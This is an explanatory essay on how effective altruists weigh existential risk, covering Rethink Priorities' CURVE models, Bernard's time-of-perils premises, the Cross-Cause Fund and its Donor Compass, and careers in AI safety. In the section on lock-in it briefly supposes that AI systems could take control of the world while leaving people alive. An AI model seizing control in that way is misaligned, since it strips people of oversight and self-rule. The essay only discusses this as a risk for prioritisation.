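How much credence a time of perils deserves is the subject of a separate report. Rethink Priorities' *Hayley Clatterbuck* page lists it among her articles, but the report's own acknowledgements name David Bernard as the author. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, examined the version most popular among people who worry about AI, and found 18 premises that it might need. They support four broader claims:

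- Existential risk is high now, mainly because of AI, and people can reduce it.
- Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts on human intentions or values, will bring the risk from every source down to a very low level and keep it there.
- The future will then be long, large and good, for animals and any conscious machines as well as for people.
- Value adds up across lives, and future lives count for about as much as present ones.

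In this argument, AI is both the main danger and the means of ending it. The danger passes only if aligned AI can prevent engineered pandemics and great-power wars and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. It must also stay aligned indefinitely and out of the hands of people who would misuse it, and there must be no unforeseen threat that it can't handle. When a reader asked which premises were weakest, Bernard named these. He most doubted that AI could reduce the other risks so drastically and stay aligned almost forever, and he thought the absence of unknown threats was the least plausible premise.

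If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that they all hold is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. Bernard offered these figures only as an illustration, and warned that multiplying a long list of steps tends to produce a misleadingly small number. The premises aren't independent. For example, an AI that can prevent pandemics can probably also stop a misaligned rival. Five premises with a 75% chance each have a 24% chance of all holding if they are independent, but a 75% chance if they are either all true or all false. Other premises are negatively correlated, because if AI is harder to align, the danger now is greater but an aligned system is less likely to stay aligned for good.

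Not all 18 premises are necessary, either. St Jules pointed out, and Bernard agreed, that a time of perils doesn't require any serious risk besides AI, only that nothing else kills everyone first. There may also be ways out of danger that don't involve AI. And the premises about whether companies will build and deploy capable AI agents look much more likely to be true now than in 2023.

So 0.56% is probably too low, but even with that figure, the answer depends on the size of the gain. Multiplied by a gain of 2v, it gives about 0.011v, hardly more than the cut is worth without a time of perils. Multiplied by the 2,000v that follows from Shulman's guess, it gives 11v. A list of doubtful premises therefore weakens the case for existential risk work only if the future at stake isn't too large, and the list is little help in estimating its size. Bernard accepts that even a 10% chance could make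 existential risk work far better in expectation than other causes. He concludes that someone who relies on this argument alone must be comfortable letting probabilities below 1% determine their decisions.

### How quickly do forecasts lose their value?

A donor may also distrust any estimate of effects in the distant future. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard tried to measure how fast that distrust should grow with time. He used eight randomized trials from development economics that followed people for 5 to 20 years. The trials tested cash grants, deworming, psychotherapy for depressed mothers and similar programmes. He used a statistical model to predict each programme's later effects from its early ones, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

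He combined these results with a standard formula for weighing a forecast against a prior, which is what someone would believe before seeing the forecast:

weight on the forecast = V₀ / (V₀ + Vₜ)

Here V₀ is the variance of the prior and Vₜ is the variance of the error in a forecast t years ahead. Bernard set the prior's mean at zero, on the grounds that a project picked at random probably has no effect, and its variance at 0.054. The error variance grew by about 0.0009 a year, so at 60 years it equals the prior's variance. The forecast then gets half the weight, and a predicted benefit of 100 becomes 50. The weight falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168.

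The formula is sound, but the data can't support numbers this precise. The margin of error around 0.0009 includes zero, so the trials don't clearly show that forecasts get worse over longer periods. Bernard also called it a "heroic assumption" that a trend measured over 20 years continues indefinitely. The weight drops to 10% after 68 years if the variance grows at an increasing rate, but only after more than 13,000 years if its growth slows.

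The result also depends on the prior's variance, V₀, being the same at every time horizon. Before seeing any evidence, a person might be less sure about a project's effects in 1,000 years than about its effects next year. If V₀ grows in proportion to Vₜ, the weight on the forecast never falls, and distance in time alone gives no reason to discount it. Rethink Priorities lists this among the report's limitations. The commenter Vasco Grilo called the point crucial, but one version of his comment has the prior's variance growing as fast as the forecast's, which removes the discount, and another has it shrinking, which makes the discount steeper.

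Even Bernard's preferred discount would not rule out astronomical value. In the long run, it gives an effect ten times as far away about a tenth of the weight, but under cubic growth, a year ten times as far away is worth about a thousand times as much. The study is a good reason to trust a trial of bednets more than a projection of the year 10,000, but it can't establish how much more.

### Lock-in and futures short of extinction

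Both models that look beyond the next few generations leave out most of what can go wrong with AI. Muñoz Morán's model covers only extinction and assumes that every year humanity survives is good. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt said in a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of the existential risk from AI, in expectation, doesn't lead to human extinction. AI systems could take control and leave people alive, or a small group could use AI to rule permanently.

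*Rethink's CURVE Sequence* suggests that the sequence's criticisms might not apply when both the good and the bad outcome would last. Extinction lasts forever but survival doesn't, because a civilization that survives one danger still faces the next. But if the first very powerful AI fixes the values that govern the world from then on, an action that improves those values has a lasting effect, and nobody else gets a later chance to do the same thing. The creation of conscious machines could be a similar moment, since they might multiply quickly and outlive humanity.

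This answers the objection about persistence but not the one about later risk. Suppose an action adds one percentage point to the chance that the world settles into a state worth an extra v per century. If extinction risk stays at 20% a century, the action's expected gain is 0.04v. If the risk falls to 0.1% a century after this one, the expected gain is 8v. The high value of lock-in therefore depends on a time of perils as much as the high value of preventing extinction does, unless whatever gets locked in can survive without people.

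Philosophers disagree about how likely lock-in is. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate on whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which humanity survives. In it, Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of efforts to change values and institutions will fade over time unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. He argued that AI could enforce institutions permanently and even keep rulers alive, and that settled star systems may be easy to defend. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

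Muñoz Morán returned to the question in March 2025, proposing a framework that covers both how long the future lasts and how good it is. That August, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) concluded in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that it is not, for standard models of population.

Many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have shifted their focus from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentrations of power. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes this shift as puzzling. It argues that predictably affecting the world trillions of years from now is extremely hard, and that this is a reason to concentrate on extinction, because its effects would certainly last.

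## What has this changed for donors and for people choosing careers?

Donors have to divide their money before anyone settles how to weigh risk or how long humanity will last. Since 2023, Rethink Priorities has built a series of tools to help them, starting with a model for comparing causes and leading to a grantmaking fund.

### The cross-cause model

The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which Rethink Priorities (2023) released as part of CURVE, compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the DALYs they avert per $1,000. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, such as how many hens a campaign reaches or how much a project lowers the yearly risk of extinction. The software draws a value at random from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times.

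Each of these samples also includes chance events. If a campaign has a 30% chance of failing, the software records no benefit in about 30% of samples and the full benefit in the rest, rather than taking 30% off the benefit in every sample. An existential risk project does nothing in most samples, because no catastrophe was coming or because one happens anyway. In a few samples it saves humanity, and in a few others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. Risk-averse donors need this detail because an average wouldn't show how often their money achieves nothing.

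By default, the model covers only the next 1,000 years and limits the population to what Earth can support. If users extend this period, people in the model eventually spread through space at a constant speed in every direction. Doubling either the speed or the time available then multiplies the volume of space they reach by eight. The results therefore depend mostly on when humanity dies out and how fast it expands, and hardly at all on how good each life is.

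When the future is long, existential risk projects have the highest expected value on the inputs that the team finds plausible. But with 150,000 samples, the estimate can be positive in one run of the model and negative in the next, and it takes billions of samples to stabilize. Suppose a project changes whether humanity survives in one sample in a million. Most batches of 150,000 would contain no such sample, while a billion samples would contain about a thousand. If the project backfired in just one sample in a batch of 150,000, it would look disastrous.

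The swings come partly from random sampling and don't occur with a formula like the one for a constant yearly risk. A bigger worry is that a few extreme values supply most of the total, which Rethink Priorities found even for fairly ordinary projects. Someone who has no idea how fast people could settle the galaxy still has to enter a range of speeds, and the top of that range can determine the result.

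The model also draws each value independently. If existential risk projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have expanded fastest, their expected value could be massively negative. Rethink Priorities knows of no particular reason to expect this, but it calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

The model also treats the causes differently. The global health figures come from outside sources such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, with a margin of uncertainty added, and the animal figures cover only the suffering of farmed animals. Only existential risk projects get credit for effects over thousands or millions of years. Their lead in the long run is therefore partly due to the model leaving out some effects of the other causes.

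### From the model to a fund

In CURVE's final post, Rethink Priorities' co-CEOs, Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, committed to using several decision theories, quantifying the value of more of their options, and making their choices transparently.

The organisation released two more tools in 2024. The Portfolio Builder divides a budget among causes according to the user's views on risk, cost-effectiveness and how quickly returns diminish. The Moral Parliament lets users represent moral theories as delegates, with more delegates for theories they find more plausible, and offers several procedures for agreeing on a budget.

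On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight existing funds. Three of these work on animal welfare and two on global health, including one focused on lead poisoning. The other three are Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and AI safety. Donors who disagree with the standard inputs can use Donor Compass, a short quiz with an advanced mode, to get a split based on their own views.

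To set the fund's split, the team first estimates what each fund achieves in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, under eight attitudes to risk. It then scores each fund under a set of worldviews (14 at launch). A worldview combines moral weights for people and animals, weights for each period, an attitude to risk, and a view about AI. Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a credence, or degree of belief.

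The model then divides an assumed budget of $200 million, $2 million at a time. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because the best opportunities usually get funded first. The final split is a weighted average of the results from several methods of combining the worldviews. The team used nine methods at launch and, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, six by November 2026.

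The method a donor uses to combine worldviews can greatly change where the money goes. *How the Donor Compass model works* gives the example of a donor with $10 million who cares only about people and has 20% credence in a risk-neutral worldview that counts the far future and 80% in one that gives very little weight to the most optimistic outcomes. If the donor divides the money between the worldviews in proportion to credence and spends each share as that worldview recommends, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor instead averages the scores, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because its score under the risk-neutral worldview is about 10³¹, compared with about 20,000 for GiveWell, and even a 20% credence leaves that difference large enough to determine the result. This is the problem of reckless theories that Beckstead and Thomas described, and dividing the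 budget between worldviews is a practical way around it.

Expected value does not always favour AI safety. In another example, a risk-neutral donor who cares about people in every period, including the far future, has $100 million to give. The model allocates $60 million to biosecurity, $40 million to nuclear safety and nothing to AI safety. The AI fund's score is 1.1 × 10³⁰, about a tenth of the other two funds' scores.

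When the same donor gives little weight to the best 2.5% of outcomes, the AI fund's score falls to −2.7 × 10³¹. Together, the two scores imply that the best outcomes contribute roughly 2.8 × 10³¹ and all the others about −2.7 × 10³¹. The fund's expected value is a small difference between much larger gains and harms. Cutting the modelled harm by less than 40% would raise the AI fund's score to Sentinel Bio's. These figures, which use data from March 2026, are better evidence of how much the scores depend on backfire risk than of how good AI safety grants are.

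### What decides the split?

At launch, 46% of the money went to animal welfare and the other 54% to the AI fund and four others. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in the division among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons than in the rest of the split, because that division depends on how much extinction risk comes from each. Small changes in their shares of the risk can move a large part of the allocation.

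Chris Leong, a commenter on the announcement, doubted that so much should go to animal projects that AI might soon make irrelevant. Davis replied that the model already allowed for this by cutting the cost-effectiveness of everything except AI safety by 40%. He based that figure on his own judgment and informal conversations with several people, including some at AI labs. But he said even a 90% cut would move little more money to AI safety, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks because it also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. Making other options less effective doesn't change how heavily a risk-averse worldview discounts projects that are unlikely to succeed. The team has since replaced the single cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective.

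Clara Torres Latorre asked whether the results would depend heavily on whether someone gave effects more than 500 years away zero weight or any weight at all. Duffy agreed that they could. In the Donor Compass examples, GiveWell is at about 20,000 and the far-future effects of biosecurity are at about 10³², so a risk-neutral donor would put biosecurity first even if they gave those effects a weight of one in 10²⁷.

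Duffy answered that the fund doesn't rely on any one weight. Five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years ahead. A very risk-averse worldview that gives the far future a 1% weight may also rule out some catastrophic risk funds, because a backfire would do lasting harm. This keeps a single large number from dominating the split, but the split now depends heavily on the credences, and Rethink Priorities says there is no clear-cut way to set them.

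Duffy also acknowledged that the far-future estimates largely assume a time of perils, an assumption Bernard had questioned. She hopes to add other patterns of risk, and perhaps a discount for uncertain forecasts similar to Bernard's. Until then, the estimates under worldviews that count the distant future probably overstate the value of preventing extinction, unless long-run risk is even lower than the model assumes.

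The complaint about unequal treatment of causes came up again here. Vasco Grilo asked why the model included effects centuries away but left out the effects of farming on ants and termites in the soil, which could outweigh the benefits to hens. Laing, whose criticisms are below, thought both kinds of effect were too uncertain to model. Duffy replied that researchers already have ways to estimate the value of preventing extinction and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad. That is a fair reason for starting with extinction, but it won't reassure a donor who worries most about causing harm.

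Nick Laing's main concern was who the researchers were. He used the AI model Claude to rank their interests and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals and that none had a special interest in global health. He argued that this matters in a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis answered that Laing had listed the wrong people, and that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher. He added that advocates of each cause had accused the team of favouring the others, and asked critics to identify specific inputs that were wrong.

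Laing's evidence was weak, but checking inputs one at a time might not reveal a slight bias shared by many of them. The best test would be a rival model built by a different team, which both men said they would welcome.

Grilo criticized the Donor Compass quiz because the lowest nonzero weight a user can give shrimp is 0.1% of a human's. Someone who thinks welfare depends on the number of neurons would choose about a millionth, a thousand times less. Davis said the quiz was deliberately simple and that such users should try the advanced mode. The missing option matters more than it may seem to in a short quiz, because small changes in the weights for invertebrates can greatly alter the share allocated to animals.

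Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* states that views about animals, risk and the far future affect the split at least as much as estimates of cost-effectiveness do. At launch, Duffy promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, which would show how much each one matters. The team was still preparing it in November 2026.

The amounts of money are small so far. Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of grants came to just over $700,000, about 0.35% of the $200 million the model assumes. By comparison, Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. For now, the work mainly gives donors a way to see which of their beliefs decide where their money should go.

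### Choosing work in AI safety

The CURVE models are about donations, so any career advice drawn from them is an inference. A donor can split a gift among several worldviews, but most people have one job at a time. The models also leave out that people can change direction as they learn more, and that their skills suit some jobs much better than others.

The team's closest thing to career advice is a talk to people interested in catastrophic risks. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) argued that a project that could remove a lot of risk may be worthwhile even if it will probably fail and has a fair chance of backfiring. With more realistic estimates of how much risk a project removes, the chance of backfiring becomes extremely important. She also favoured projects with lasting effects, and suggested that improving the quality of humanity's future may be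 worth more than making survival more likely.

Different attitudes to risk favour different kinds of work. Someone averse to the worst outcomes should avoid projects that could make extinction or a lasting AI dictatorship more likely. Someone who wants to make a difference has reason to choose work that does good even if no catastrophe is coming. People who dislike ambiguity have reason to favour research that narrows the uncertainty and projects with predictable effects. Clatterbuck's example of a predictable project was giving protective equipment to a hospital, which is much more predictable than changing how a country is governed.

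In biosecurity, she thought protective equipment and air filtration did well under all three attitudes. She ranked technology for producing vaccines quickly second, since it might also make viruses easier to engineer. She ranked hunting for dangerous viruses or creating them in a laboratory last, because people could misuse the knowledge. In AI, she considered governance and evaluations safer options. She put a pause in development in the middle, since less scrupulous developers might use it to get ahead, and ranked designing and deploying new agentic capabilities last.

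Clatterbuck told her audience to treat these rankings with caution, and the AI rankings need the most caution. "Governance" covers both reporting rules and attempts to reshape a whole industry, and an evaluation can do harm if people treat a pass as proof that a system is safe. Rethink Priorities warns that one bad action in AI policy could damage related projects. Someone choosing between jobs would learn more by asking how a particular project could make things worse, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it, than from the name of the field.

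An audience member asked what individual donors or people working on a cause should take from CURVE. Clatterbuck said the answer depended partly on their attitudes to risk, but that animal welfare had looked good under every approach the team tried. That applies to careers only if the person would be about as effective in animal welfare as elsewhere and accepts something like Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much animals can suffer.

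### One person's odds and a community's odds

People who want to make a difference may be put off AI safety because they think their own work will probably achieve nothing. But a community can have a good chance of success even when each member's chance is small. Suppose 100 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of a breakthrough that would save 100,000 lives, and a second breakthrough would add nothing. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose also that each researcher could instead take a job that is certain to save 200 lives.

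Under the moderate difference-making aversion in Duffy's report, a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives counts as only about 83 lives, so a researcher deciding alone would take a safe job that saves 200. But if the same rule applies to a group of 100 researchers, their research counts as about 50,000 lives, while 100 safe jobs save 20,000, so the group should do the research. Clatterbuck later suggested that what matters is whether *someone* makes a difference, which supports applying the rule to the group. People who maximize expected value would choose the research anyway.

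The argument doesn't hold if the researchers are likely to fail together. Suppose they all depend on one idea about how to align AI, which has a 10% chance of being right, and each has a 10% chance of success if it is. Each researcher still has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63% to 10%. The safe jobs are then better for the group, both on expected value and under risk aversion. A newcomer can therefore add more by working on a neglected approach than by joining a crowded one, even if the two look equally promising.

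Backfire risks add up across a community too. If each researcher also has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the group has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of causing at least one. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, however many researchers contributed to it. Each researcher's expected benefit and expected harm are then equal, at 1,000 lives, but the group's expected harm is about 95,000 lives and its expected benefit only 63,000, because many breakthroughs would duplicate one another. A community that encourages long shots therefore needs to be stricter about projects that could do harm than about projects that could merely fail.

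Adding more researchers also doesn't help much when nobody knows the odds. If each researcher's chance is really one in a million, 100 of them have only a 1 in 10,000 chance between them, and someone averse to ambiguity has as much reason to hesitate as before.
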